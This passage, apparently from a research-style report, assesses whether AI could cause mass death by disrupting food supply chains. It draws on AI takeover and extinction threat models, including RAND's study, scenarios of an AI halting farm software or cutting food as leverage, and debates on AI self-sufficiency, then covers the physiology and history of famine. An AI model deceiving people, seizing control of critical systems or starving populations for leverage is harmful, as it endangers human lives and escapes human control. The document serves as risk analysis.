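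People would also fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for including feedback that makes the danger worse but not feedback that slows it, such as protest, organised opposition and changes in public opinion. This is a strong objection to any story in which billions of people go hungry over many years without changing their governments' course. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss protest, but think AI surveillance and policing could make it ineffective. Jedlička still expects serious social conflict over AI, possibly before the most advanced systems arrive.

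The outcome depends mainly on whether people use their political power while they still have it. Today's voters can tax land, give everyone shares in AI companies and refuse to let machines own property. If they adopt these measures before their labour loses its value, later governments would have to repeal existing protections, which is harder than never enacting them.

### Early signs and the span of years

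Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking labour's share of GDP, AI's own share, the amount that AI systems spend without supervision, and the fraction of big corporate decisions that AI makes. They would also watch how far AI takes over law-making and security. More direct signs of danger to food would be:

- farmland rents that follow the price of electricity instead of the price of crops;
- developers taking good cropland while poorer land is still available;
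- poor households spending a growing share of their income on food, in years with good harvests;
- laws that let AI systems own land or vote, or that remove people's rights to benefits.

National harvests and current wages could both mislead someone trying to judge this risk. The 2026 American wheat harvest is the smallest since 1970, yet USDA expects the world to end the season with 276 million tonnes of wheat in store, about four months' consumption. Rising wages wouldn't prove that people were safe, because the economists Korinek and Suh find in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) that wages can rise while machines take over some tasks and then collapse as automation nears completion. Full automation takes five years in their most aggressive scenario.

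Critch has given the earliest dates for deaths. In a 2024 essay that Kulveit and colleagues quote, he estimated a 50% chance that humanity gradually hands control to AI and dies out as a result. If this happened, he thought the handover would most likely come between 2030 and 2040, and the last people would die between 2040 and 2050. These are personal estimates that include deaths from pollution and war as well as from lost resources. Kulveit and colleagues give no dates of their own.

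Based on the land figures, the process would probably be slower unless electricity use grew faster than any large economy has sustained. If it grew 10% a year, solar panels would take about 40 years to fill the world's cropland, and at 25% they would take about 17. High food prices could start killing the poorest people much earlier, and a million excess deaths could build up within a few years. A global catastrophe spread over 15 years would mean about 55 million extra deaths a year, nearly doubling the current number. Extinction would also require someone to take the land from people who grow their own food, because high prices alone can't starve a family that keeps its field and eats its own harvest.

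## The case that food disruption would fall far short

Sceptics have good arguments against both the fast and the slow route. People are numerous and scattered, an AI would need some of them alive, hunger leaves time to react, and organisations are slow to hand over control. But sceptics developed most of these arguments in debates about extinction, and some of the arguments don't rule out a million deaths, which is a far lower threshold.

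### People are numerous, scattered and adaptable

The RAND researchers Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon tested this argument in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). As Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, they hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are "too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed", and then tried to disprove it. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They counted only the death of every human as success, which excluded the collapse of civilisation and any smaller number of deaths.

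They looked at nuclear weapons, pathogens and geoengineering (deliberately changing the climate). They did not study food.

They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads, the explosions couldn't reach everyone, the radiation wouldn't contaminate all the farmland, and some people would probably live through the nuclear winter. They couldn't rule out extinction from pathogens. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. But a combination of diseases might kill nearly everyone it reached, and the AI would then have to find the communities that had isolated themselves.

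Geoengineering was the strongest challenge to the RAND researchers' hypothesis. Factories can make gases that warm the planet far more than carbon dioxide does, and enough of these gases could leave people with nowhere to live. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the researchers calling this "a true extinction threat", though they were unsure what AI would add.

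They concluded that an AI could cause extinction only if it set out to do so, controlled the physical systems involved, could deceive people or win their help, and could keep running without human maintainers. They thought none of their scenarios could happen by accident.

Nuclear winter is the closest comparison, because it would kill mainly by ruining harvests. If some people could survive that, more should survive a failure that stopped food deliveries but left harvests intact. Being scattered also protects people better against a delivery failure than against a disease, since the failure harms only those who depend on deliveries. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a catastrophe that caused extinction would have to kill virtually everyone across all the environments where people live, leave any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce, and defeat every attempt to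 respond. A breakdown in food deliveries would fall far short of that.

Food disruption that fell short of extinction could still cause mass death. An event that spared 99.98% of humanity would kill about 1.7 million people. One that killed a tenth of humanity would leave about 7.5 billion survivors, so the RAND researchers would have counted it as a failure. Their work gives good grounds for doubting that food disruption alone could cause extinction, but it doesn't help much in judging the two smaller outcomes.

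The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to raise awareness of extinction risks, replied that RAND had set the wrong test, because an AI could take control without killing everyone. The AI would only have to make people stop resisting, the group argued, and could then do anything else at its own pace. It cited the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, or roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population, and was followed by the country's surrender. The group also saw no reason why a very capable AI would keep to the three methods RAND had studied.

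Both points are fair, but the Dutch surrendered to an army already in their country, and other countries freed them five years later. An AI that could stop deliveries but could not occupy territory would be in a weaker position. The reply also implies that starvation would be less necessary, because an AI that could win control with a small number of deaths would have little reason to starve millions at that stage. It might do so later, but then the important event would be the loss of control, and hunger would be one of several possible consequences.

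The RAND researchers' own reply applies better to food. They noted that an attacker might combine several methods, and that the survivors of a collapse would be "far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe". A famine that killed a tenth of humanity would not be enough to cause extinction, but it could contribute to it by leaving the survivors less able to cope with a pandemic or a run of bad harvests.

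### An AI would need the people it starved

AI Impacts objects that an AI would doom itself by killing the people who keep it running. This objection is even stronger for starvation, because power station workers would leave their posts to look for food well before they died. The AI could start losing electricity while most people were still alive and able to fight back.

AI Impacts accepts that the AI might learn to do the work itself, but points out that much of the knowledge exists only in the heads of engineers, who pass it on through apprenticeship. If the AI hadn't practised, its survival would depend on untested skills. If it did practise, people would probably notice, because running a chip factory is hard to hide. It could also persuade or force skilled people to keep working for it, but it would need the cooperation of specialists in many countries.

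People in online debates disagree about how long an AI could last without human workers. Some expect power grids to fail within days or weeks of losing their staff, and most computers to stop with them. Others reply that solar panels last for decades, and that a few surviving robots could salvage chips and build more robots from scrap. Doubters think each scrap-built robot would be less reliable than the one that built it. This kind of salvage would require robots far more capable than today's, and an AI that could wait for better robots would be reckless to rely on it.

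Estimates differ widely on how long an AI system would have to wait before it could survive without people. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, calls a population of AI systems "self-sufficient" if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. The systems would need robots to maintain power lines and buildings, and eventually to mine quartz, make chips and build power stations. Early in 2026, Cotra wrote that this might happen within five years and was more likely than not within ten. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median estimate of 50 years.

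Lee and Cotra disagree partly about robot hardware. Lee says that robots still can't match the human hand, and that a machine which needs repairs after a few days can't replace a human body that works for decades. Cotra thinks poor control software is the bigger obstacle, and expects it to improve quickly. They also disagree about unwritten knowledge. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies have good commercial reasons to train AI on this knowledge, and that a clever enough AI could work out the rest by trial and error. That is plausible in a working economy, but an AI would have much less time for trial and error during a famine with the power failing.

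An AI might also be able to replace human experts while it still needs human workers. Luisa Rodriguez, introducing a podcast episode about a future robot economy, describes an AI coaching unskilled workers through construction tasks by phone. Lee agrees that an AI might be able to direct a whole society this way a decade or more before robots could do all the work, though he hopes people would refuse.

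The risk of mass death depends partly on how many people an AI needs. Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people, less than 1% of humanity, to sustain today's AI systems. The number could be larger because those people depend on farmers, doctors and parts suppliers. Lee points out that the work is also scattered, so if a mineral comes from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine. An AI that depended on tens or hundreds of millions of people would have a strong reason not to cut off food everywhere, but much less reason to protect a country that supplied it with nothing. A famine there could kill a million people without disrupting the AI's supply of power and chips.

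The argument also assumes, as AI Impacts acknowledges, that the AI plans ahead and wants to survive. An AI without long-term goals might not care about its own survival, though it would also have less reason to seize resources by killing people. Some humans have killed others knowing they would die too. AI Impacts considers such killing less worrying than killing for power, but doesn't dismiss it.

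Accidents are a more serious gap in the argument that an AI would hold back to protect its own electricity supply. That motive wouldn't prevent an ordering system from failing, or a group of systems from reacting badly to one another. RAND's finding that extinction couldn't happen by accident doesn't rule out an accident that kills a million people, because that would need far less persistence than killing everyone.

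The argument that an AI acting alone would destroy its own support by cutting food supplies also leaves out people who might use AI for their own aims. Axios lists the use of powerful AI as a weapon as one of experts' two main fears, along with loss of control. A government that used AI to cut off an enemy's food could expect its own power stations to keep running, though it might fear retaliation or the loss of trade.

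### Hunger is slow and visible, and other weapons are faster

The economist Noah Smith describes how an AI could cause mass starvation in *Updated thoughts on AI risk* (2026). Nearly all farm and food-processing machinery in rich countries runs on software, and Smith expects AI to write all of that software before long. He argues that an AI could then bring down civilisation by stopping the machines, and that the entire human population would begin to starve within a few weeks.

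An AI system could not quickly cause mass death by disrupting farms, because people could eat stored grain for a while and many of the world's farmers use little or no software. Shutting down mills and bakeries would affect people much sooner.

Smith writes that starving everyone would be easier than hunting people down with robots but "still a little bit hard", and he is much more afraid of engineered viruses. A disease spreads by itself and may travel a long way before anyone notices it, while starving a country would take weeks or months of continued effort.

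Everyone would also notice as soon as the shops were empty, and they would have some time to switch systems off, run others by hand and share out the remaining food. Smith expects other AI systems to help, because no company has a monopoly on AI. If one system sabotaged the harvesters, people could probably use another to repair them. This help would fail if the AI systems worked together, or if the hostile one locked everyone else out.

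The repair could also fail if nobody understood the software well enough to supervise it. Smith cites an experiment by Anthropic, an AI company, in which programmers learned to use an unfamiliar code library. Those who had AI assistance scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards than those who coded by hand. The quiz covered things they had used minutes earlier, so it measured how much people learn from one task rather than whether a country's engineers would forget how to repair its food systems. But if companies hire fewer programmers and let AI do the difficult work, learning less from each task could lead to that wider loss of skill.

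The comparison with disease is a weak reason to dismiss food disruption, though it is a good reason to worry more about disease. It matters only when an attacker is choosing among weapons, so it doesn't apply to accidents. An AI that already ran warehouses might also use the control it had, even if a virus would kill more people. Cutting food supplies would suit an AI that was making threats, because it could restore them if its demands were met, but it couldn't recall a virus after releasing it.

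Because hunger kills slowly, people have time to restart food deliveries, which makes mass death less likely as well as extinction. But people can see a famine coming and still be unable to relieve it, as in Sudan, where fighting keeps food out despite UN warnings. The argument is also weaker against the slow route, in which food prices rise over many years. Each increase may have an ordinary explanation, such as a drought or a war, and there may never be a day when everyone agrees that an emergency has begun.

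### Organisations hand over control slowly

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give a reason to think it might be a long time before an AI gets control of food supplies. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they think the pace of that transformation will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on how quickly AI improves. One of their examples is that AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years.

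They don't discuss food, but food companies face similar delays. Before an AI can run a supermarket chain's warehouses, the chain has to buy it, connect it to old equipment, test it and decide who is responsible when it orders too little bread. At any of these steps, managers can reject the AI, limit what it may do, or keep staff who can do the job without it.

Lee gives a small example from meal delivery. About six years ago, he went to see the robots that the company Starship uses to carry lunches along pavements. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but the robots still aren't everywhere. Lee doesn't know exactly why, but suspects a mixture of repairs, human labour and low profit margins. Food companies often have low margins too, although that can also push them to replace staff sooner.

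Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose answers are easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. This gap may not slow AI's adoption in the food supply chain much, because a lot of the work there is easy to check. A company can check a forecast of tomorrow's bread sales by tomorrow evening, so it can quickly see whether an AI forecasts better than the old program and, if so, hand over the job.

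Slow adoption also doesn't prevent dependence. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which they call "normal" technologies despite their enormous effects. Electricity took decades to spread, and cities now can't feed themselves for long without it. If AI follows the same course, food companies will have longer to prepare, but they may end up just as dependent on it.

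Cotra expects regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks to delay adoption in the AI industry by no more than a couple of years once the technology works, because the industry is lightly regulated and keen on new tools. Those reasons apply less to food companies, which must follow hygiene rules and often have old machinery. But an AI that breaks into a company's computers doesn't have to wait for the company to adopt it, so slow adoption protects much better against companies trusting an AI they shouldn't than against an attack.

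Kapoor and colleagues still see a need for defences that would work if someone misused a model or its training went wrong, because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They call resilience the most neglected of these defences. For a food company, resilience could mean using the years before AI runs its warehouses to make sure that enough staff can still run them without it.

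## How quickly people die when food runs short

If food deliveries stopped, the time available to restart them would depend on how long people could live on their body fat and muscle and whatever food still got through. A healthy adult with clean water can usually survive several weeks without eating, and many months on half the usual amount of food. When armies cut off food to cities in the Second World War, deaths peaked five to ten months later.

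### What starvation does to the body

The body first uses up the sugar that the liver stores as glycogen. The liver holds about 120 grams of it, according to *Evidence for the Adverse Effect of Starvation on Bone Quality*. That supplies about 480 kilocalories (kcal, the "calories" on food packets), a fifth of what an average person uses in a day (2,400 kcal, according to *The physiology of survival*). Most of the glycogen is gone within 24 hours.

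The brain still needs sugar, so the liver and kidneys make it, mainly out of protein from muscle. If muscle loss continued at this rate, people would soon become too weak to live. But *Diverging metabolic programmes and behaviours during states of starvation* explains that after about two days the body starts to rely on ketones. The liver makes these from fat, and the brain can burn them in place of sugar. Muscle loss slows, and for several weeks people live mainly on their fat. Once the fat runs out, the body has only protein left to burn, including protein from the muscles of the heart and chest.

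A rough sum shows how long the fat might last. A kilogram of fat holds about 9,000 kcal. If someone has F kilograms of fat, uses u kcal a day and eats i kcal a day, the fat lasts

9,000 × F ÷ (u − i) days.

A lean man who rests all day uses about 1,400 kcal, so 10 kg of body fat would last him about 64 days without food. If he has to walk to work and carry water, and uses 2,400 kcal a day, it would last 38 days. If he rests and eats 700 kcal a day, it would last 129 days. These estimates are crude, because people also burn muscle, use less energy as they lose weight, and may die of something else before their fat runs out.

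Medical estimates are similar. *From Fasting to Caloric Restriction* estimates that people who have water can survive roughly 40 to 80 days without food, though permanent damage may begin after 15 to 30 days. *Providing health care in politically charged contexts*, a study of a hunger strike by asylum seekers in Germany, cites an average survival time of two to three months for people of normal weight who take fluids. Hunger strikers can rest and may have doctors nearby, so the lower estimates probably fit a city without food better. People generally die when they have lost 40–50% of their weight, or when their body mass index (BMI, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) falls below 13. A healthy BMI is about 18.5 to 25.

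Many people in a famine die before they get that thin, because a starved body is bad at fighting infection. *Infant and child mortality in the Netherlands 1935–47* (de Zwarte, Ekamper and Lumey, 2023) explains that young children and old people catch infections more easily and recover more slowly even in normal times, and that famine makes this worse. Sanitation and medicine largely determine how many people die of infection in a famine. According to a survey of wartime famines on the economics site VoxEU, most victims in Europe and Japan died directly of starvation, while most victims elsewhere died of infectious diseases.

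People without water die in about seven to ten days, long before hunger would kill them. Dirty water causes diarrhoea, which is especially dangerous for babies.

Cold and exhaustion also shorten survival. In December 1942 the German army flew a pathologist, Hans Girgensohn, to its surrounded troops at Stalingrad to find out why unwounded soldiers were dying so quickly. The soldiers had some food every day but died faster than hunger strikers who took only water. As The New York Review of Books recounts, Girgensohn carried out more than fifty autopsies and concluded that the men could absorb only half of what they ate because of cold, stress and exhaustion.

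People can die when they suddenly start eating again after a long fast. The return to food can severely disturb the body's chemistry, a condition doctors call refeeding syndrome.

### The Minnesota experiment

The best measurements of prolonged hunger come from an experiment that the physiologist Ancel Keys ran at the University of Minnesota in 1944 and 1945 to learn how to bring starved people back to health. His subjects were male conscientious objectors. Hargrove, Heinz and Heinz (2008) reanalysed the results for 32 of them, aged 20 to 33, in *Modeling transitions in body composition*.

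The men ate normally for 12 weeks, averaging 3,492 kcal a day by the end. For the next 24 weeks they had two meals a day, mostly of cereal, bread, potatoes, turnips and cabbage. These averaged 1,621 kcal a day in the first 12 weeks and 1,514 in the second 12, a little under half of what the men were used to. They still had to walk 22 miles a week and do cleaning and maintenance work. They then had 20 weeks of recovery.

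| Average for the 32 men | Before | After 12 weeks | After 24 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight (kg) | 69.4 | 57.3 | 52.6 |
| Fat (kg) | 9.8 | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| Energy used at rest (kcal a day) | 1,608 | 1,100 | 994 |
| Grip strength (kg) | 58.2 | 47.2 | 41.8 |
| Fitness test score | 64.1 | 33.1 | 18.1 |

None of the men died, but they lost 24% of their weight and over two-thirds of their fat, and became very unfit. They also came to need much less food. Hargrove and colleagues calculated from the men's remaining lean tissue that they should have been using 1,486 kcal a day at rest, but they were using only 994.

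This is why their weight loss slowed. It followed the curve

weight after t weeks = 49.6 + 19.8 × e^(−0.079t) kilograms,

so half of the eventual loss came in the first nine weeks, and the men's weight would have settled near 49.6 kg if they had carried on. That is a BMI of about 15.5, dangerously thin but still above 13.

The researchers partly caused the levelling-off. They had planned a weight curve for each man and adjusted his bread and potatoes to keep him on it. But on average they gave the men slightly less food in the second half, when weight loss was slowing, so the men had also adapted.

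The Minnesota Starvation Experiment shows that fit young men can live on half rations for at least six months if they have heating, clean water and doctors. It didn't test how long a baby or a frail 80-year-old would last, or what would happen in an epidemic. The men also knew when they would get full meals again. In the worst famines, people get far less than the roughly 1,500 kcal a day that the men ate.

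### Leningrad, 1941–42

German forces closed the siege of Leningrad, now St Petersburg, on 8 September 1941, with 2.46 million people inside. *The streets became avenues of the dead* (Kantor 2018) uses secret police archives to trace food supplies and deaths over the next six months. In peacetime the city had stored little food and depended on constant deliveries, much as modern cities do.

On the day the siege closed, an air raid set fire to the main food warehouses. A diarist quoted in The New York Review of Books thought six months' food had burned, but according to Kantor, the fire destroyed enough flour and sugar for one to three days. A count a few days later found that, at newly reduced rations, the troops and civilians in the city had enough grain and flour for 35 days, meat for 33 days and fats for 45 days.

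Little food then came in across Lake Ladoga, the only route left. In the first 20 days of October the city needed 13,713 tonnes of flour and received 3,650. Officials kept cutting the bread ration. At the start of September, workers got 600 grams a day, office staff 400, and children and the unemployed 300. From 20 November, workers got 250 grams and almost everyone else 125. A woman who worked at a bakery remembered that flour made up only 40% of the bread, and that the rest included oilseed cake, cellulose and malt.

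By late December the shops were giving out almost nothing but bread. The official ration for dependants had fallen to 460 kcal a day, but they actually got closer to 300, according to *The mothers have eaten unripe grapes*.

The next table shows registered deaths, which averaged about 3,500 a month before the war. The 1941 figures come from police reports that Kantor found. The 1942 figures come from the city's statistical office, according to *The Struggle between Life and Death* (Sobolev and Khodyakov, 2021), a Russian review of research on the siege.

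| Month | Registered deaths | Multiple of pre-war average |
|---|---|---|
| October 1941 | 6,199 | 1.8 |
| November | 9,183 | 2.6 |
| December | 52,612 | 15 |
| January 1942 | 101,583 | 29 |
| February | 107,477 | 31 |
| March | 98,966 | 28 |
| April | 79,769 | 23 |
| May | 53,183 | 15 |
| June | 33,766 | 10 |
| July | 17,725 | 5 |
| August | 8,965 | 2.6 |
| September | 4,669 | 1.3 |

Deaths rose fairly slowly for nearly three months, while people lived on shrinking rations and their own fat, and then very fast. The police counted 9,541 deaths in the first ten days of December and 18,447 in the next ten. Deaths peaked in February, five months after the siege closed and nearly three months after the bread ration reached its lowest level. Nearly 16 people in every 10,000 were then dying each day, about eight times the IPC's famine threshold. This rate is based on the larger population of the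 previous September, so the true rate was higher.

Deaths kept rising for two months after officials began to raise the bread ration on 25 December. At the end of March, the city's health department reported that starvation was still the main cause of death, although people were eating better. Many were probably too ill by then for a little more bread to save them.

Hunger also made infections deadlier. In one month of early 1942, officials recorded a specific cause for only 14,657 of about 100,500 deaths. Acute inflammation of the gut accounted for 6,257 of these, pneumonia for 3,328 and tuberculosis of the lungs for 1,554. The health department thought infections were mostly striking people already weakened by starvation.

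Cold and the loss of basic services also made the hunger worse. Temperatures that winter fell to between −20 and −32 °C, homes had no electricity, and the sewers stopped working in December. For several days in January the bakeries made no bread, officially because they had no power. City leaders took two days to think of handing out flour instead.

Nobody knows exactly how many people died in the siege of Leningrad. The Soviet government's official figure was 641,803 deaths from hunger. In 1965, Sobolev and another Leningrad historian raised the estimate to at least 800,000 civilians, and some later estimates exceed a million. Hass and Lomagin explain in *Seeing like a Starving State* that families hid deaths to keep using the dead person's ration card, and that many refugees had never registered with the city. But the burial service earned more when it reported more burials. If 800,000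 is right, about a third of the people in the city died. The share may have been higher among adults. Another historian used residents' registers to trace everyone over 15 on one typical street, and found that 522 of the 1,293 had died by January 1944.

People with better access to food were less likely to die. According to The New York Review of Books, about 15% of Communist Party members died, roughly half the rate for the whole city.

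### Occupied Greece and the Netherlands

In Greece, famine followed the German occupation and an Allied naval blockade, which cut off imports in 1941. About 300,000 people died, about 5% of the population. According to VoxEU, official rations were minimal, the authorities had little control over supplies, and people had to buy much of their food on the black market. Some traded clothes, medicines or sex for food.

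German troops entered Athens in April 1941, and deaths there peaked the following winter, about eight to ten months later. The harvest in between is one likely reason the delay was longer. Swedish ships carrying foreign food helped from late 1942, according to VoxEU, but the worst winter had already passed. Local relief worked in some places. On the island of Chios, where soup kitchens fed schoolchildren, 10- to 14-year-olds did not come to make up a larger share of deaths in the towns.

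The western Netherlands had a shorter famine with much better records. Rations there were adequate until September 1944, when Dutch railway workers went on strike to help the advancing Allies. The German occupiers responded by banning food transport to the west, and the large cities had used up their stocks by November, according to *Cohort profile*. The Germans partly lifted the ban that month, but frozen canals, a lack of fuel and the fighting kept food scarce. Official rations fell below 750 kcal a day by the end of November and to 500 in January. They averaged 667 kcal a day over the famine, according to *DNA methylation signatures link prenatal famine exposure to growth and metabolism*.

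Doctors reported the first deaths from starvation in November 1944. These deaths rose sharply after January and peaked in March 1945, five to six months after the Germans stopped food transport. The famine ended with liberation in May, but people were still dying of hunger in July.

The six largest cities in the western Netherlands had about 23,000 excess deaths between September 1944 and July 1945, according to a study that de Zwarte and colleagues cite. VoxEU puts deaths from the whole famine at 15,000 to 25,000. About 2.6 million people lived in the region's towns, so if 23,000 is right, excess deaths were just under 1% of that population.

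Babies suffered most. In Amsterdam, Rotterdam and The Hague, the yearly infant death rate rose from 301 per 10,000 before the war to 922 during the famine, mainly because of diarrhoea and other gut diseases. The rate rose from 26 to 109 for children aged one to four, and from 9 to 27 for those aged five to fourteen. Hunger doesn't explain all of this increase. The infant death rate also more than doubled in the rest of the country, from 427 to 908 per 10,000, which suggests that fighting and other wartime conditions played a part.

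The Dutch must have eaten more than their official rations. A resting adult who used 1,400 kcal a day and ate only 667 would have burned about 17 kg of fat over the seven months, which is more than many lean people have. Officials had set wartime rations assuming that households would find another 20% elsewhere, and many people must have found much more than that during the famine.

The Dutch also had help that Leningrad lacked. Soup kitchens gave between a third and a half of urban schoolchildren at least three extra meals a week, and local groups moved more than 40,000 children to foster families in the north-east, where there was more food. Health services kept up basic hygiene, which helped prevent major epidemics. The famine had two causes, a German ban and a collapse of transport, so the Dutch food administration could work with the German authorities to limit the damage after November.

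### Gaza in 2025

Gaza is a recent case of famine in a crowded, mostly urban territory. On 2 March 2025 Israel stopped all food and other supplies from entering, and from 19 May it let in limited amounts. On 22 August the IPC announced famine in Gaza Governorate, which includes Gaza City, and said that more than half a million people across the territory were in Catastrophe. The announcement came nearly six months after the cut, but people were not well fed at the start because they had already been through 17 months of war and repeated shortages.

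The IPC relied on household surveys, which showed an extreme lack of food, and on aid workers' measurements of children's upper arms, which are quicker to take than weight and height. In July, about 16% of the young children measured in Gaza City were acutely malnourished. The IPC's famine threshold for arm measurements is 15%, instead of the usual 30%. Nobody had a reliable survey of deaths, so the IPC's reviewers inferred from the other evidence that the death rate had probably crossed the famine threshold.

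Israel's government rejected the finding, accusing the IPC of lowering its malnutrition threshold and relying on data from Hamas. The first accusation is weak, because the IPC had used the same threshold for arm measurements in earlier famines. The lack of data on deaths is a bigger problem. Gaza's health ministry had recorded about 460 deaths from malnutrition by early October, while the famine threshold for deaths is equivalent to 200 a day in an area of about a million people.

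Some of that gap exists because doctors may record only a disease as the cause of death when hunger also played a part. In the Netherlands, there were probably about three times as many deaths related to malnutrition as death certificates showed. But tripling Gaza's count would still leave it far below 200 a day. Either many deaths went unrecorded, which is plausible in a war zone with few working hospitals, or the death rate was below the threshold. By December 2025, after a ceasefire had let more food in, the IPC no longer found famine anywhere in Gaza.

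### What a sudden cut would do to a well-fed population

| Case | Food per person per day | Duration | From cut to peak in deaths | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No food, with water | 0 kcal | Until death | About 40–80 days | Nearly everyone |
| Leningrad, 1941–42 | 300–460 kcal for dependants at the worst | About 8 months of very high deaths | 5 months | About a third, over the whole siege |
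| Western Netherlands, 1944–45 | 667 kcal in official rations, plus other food | 7 months | 5–6 months | Just under 1% of townspeople |
| Greece, 1941–42 | No reliable average | More than a year | 8–10 months | About 5% |
| Gaza, 2025 | No reliable average | 11 weeks with no deliveries, then months of shortage | Unknown | Unknown |
| Minnesota experiment | 1,514–1,621 kcal | 24 weeks | No deaths | None of 32 |

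If deliveries to a well-fed city stopped completely but clean water kept running, hunger alone would kill few healthy adults in the first month. Gruetzemacher may be right that supply chains could collapse after days without computers, but people would not starve to death that quickly. Babies who depend on formula, very old people and those who are already ill would be at risk much sooner than healthy adults.

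If a city had ten days' food and nothing more arrived, most deaths would come roughly 50 to 90 days after deliveries stopped. People would survive longer if they rationed the food or if some deliveries got through.

The five months between the start of the siege of Leningrad and the peak in deaths may overstate how long another city would have. People there ate from stocks for the first ten weeks, and deaths began to rise sharply within about three weeks of the bread ration reaching its lowest level. A city with smaller stocks could reach that stage sooner. Many people in rich countries now carry much more fat than the lean man in the earlier calculation, and 20 kg of fat provides twice as much energy as 10 kg. But these countries also have more old people and more people who rely on daily medicines, so an average survival time based on body fat would obscure many early deaths.

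How much food still arrives matters more than how long the shortage lasts. The Dutch famine and the worst of the hunger in Leningrad both lasted seven or eight months. If a city of ten million lost the same share of its people as the Dutch towns did, about 90,000 would die. If it lost the same share as Leningrad, more than three million would die. At Leningrad's death rate in February 1942, the city would reach a million deaths in about 64 days. A shortage like the Dutch one would have to affect about 110 million people to kill a million.

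The delay before deaths rise gives people time to act, but it could easily mislead them about how serious the shortage is. Two months into the siege of Leningrad, deaths were still less than three times their normal level, yet people had already lost much of their fat and the worst of the winter was still to come. A government that waited for deaths to rise before treating a food shortage as an emergency would be too late for many of those already starving. It would do better to track people's weight and how many days of food are left.

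## How cities and the countryside would differ

If lorries stopped delivering food, people in cities would usually run out first, because most of the food would be stuck on farms and in silos. Yet in several of the worst famines of the twentieth century, villagers died at much higher rates than townspeople because governments and merchants were still moving food out of the villages. How a place fares therefore depends partly on how much food it has stored, and partly on who can still move food and where they send it.

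### How long Shanghai could manage

Shanghai's nearly 25 million people rely heavily on food from outside the city. *Transport-capacity thresholds for urban nutrition security under extreme food-supply disruptions* (Zhang and Jiang, 2026) calculates how much of its normal deliveries the city would need in an emergency. In 2023 the average resident consumed 462 grams of grain, 57 grams of cooking oil and 286 grams of meat a day. Farms in the city supplied two-thirds of the vegetables and a quarter of the grain, but almost none of the oil, beef or mutton.

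Zhang and Jiang didn't have full data on the city's reserves, so they relied on official standards. The Chinese government requires 36 large and medium-sized cities to hold more than 15 days' supply of grain and cooking oil, and Zhang and Jiang assumed 15. For perishable foods such as meat, milk and vegetables, they used a guideline from another city, Shenzhen, and assumed three days' supply for a tenth of the residents, which would last about seven hours if shared among everyone.

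They set a minimum emergency diet of 2,100 kcal per person per day, with 10–15% of the energy from protein, 20–30% from fat and the rest from carbohydrate. In their main scenario, no fruit or vegetables arrive from outside, because the remaining lorries carry foods that contain more energy. The model also spreads the reserves evenly over the whole disruption. The most that each person can eat of any one food in a day is therefore

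p + R ÷ H + t × M,

where p is the amount local farms produce per person per day, R is the reserve per person, H is the length of the disruption in days, M is the normal daily delivery per person, and t is the share of normal deliveries that still arrives. The model is linear, which means that each extra gram of a food always adds the same amount of energy and nutrients. A computer then searches for the mix of foods that meets the standard with the smallest t.

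Under these assumptions, Shanghai could feed everyone to the standard for 15 days with no deliveries at all. Longer disruptions would require a rapidly growing share of normal deliveries, and the share depends heavily on the size of the reserves:

| Length of disruption | Main scenario: 15 days of grain and oil, 3 of perishables | Smaller reserves: 10 days and 2 days | Larger reserves: 20 days and 4 days |
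|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days | 34% | 65% | 4% |
| 30 days | 62% | 84% | 40% |
| 45 days | 84% | 99% | 69% |

Grain largely explains these figures. The emergency diet contains about 560 grams of grain a day, which is more than people normally eat, because grain replaces most of the meat. Local farms provide 112 grams of this. Spread over 30 days, the reserve provides another 231 grams a day. Deliveries have to supply the remaining 217 grams, which is 62% of the 350 grams that normally arrive. Spread over 45 days, the same reserve provides only 154 grams a day, so deliveries have to supply much more.

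Zhang and Jiang present these percentages as planning references for Shanghai, not as predictions. They assume, too optimistically, that the city could get all its reserves out of the warehouses and share them equally. Their model leaves out spoiled food, broken refrigerators and people who can't get to a distribution point.

The model is strict about the sources of people's energy as well as the total. Zhang and Jiang's data imply that if half of normal deliveries arrived for 30 days, the city would have about 2,500 kcal per person per day, well above the 2,100 kcal standard. The model still counts this as a failure because too much of the energy would come from fat and protein. Hungry people would eat the pork and cooking oil anyway. Failing to meet the model's standard therefore means a poorer diet at first, and a city could fall some way below it before anyone starved.

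Zhang and Jiang also estimate that Shanghai would need about 70% of its normal deliveries to keep eating as it does now, mainly because of meat. But they subtract the city's entire reserve from a single day's needs, so the estimate applies only to the first day. After that, Shanghai would need nearly all of its normal deliveries to maintain the same diet.

### Stocks in Britain, Switzerland and Finland

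British wholesalers and supermarkets had roughly ten days' food in their warehouses, according to 2012 government figures that the fact-checking charity Full Fact reported in *Is the UK's food supply hanging in the balance?* The estimate assumes normal demand and leaves out some smaller shops, as well as fresh and chilled food. The omission of fresh and chilled food is large, because about half the food people eat in Britain now passes through refrigerated storage and transport, according to the National Audit Office.

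In a 2025 government survey, 66% of people said they had enough non-perishable, ready-to-eat food to last their household about three days. The other third may have had flour, rice or frozen food, but they would need working kitchens to use much of it.

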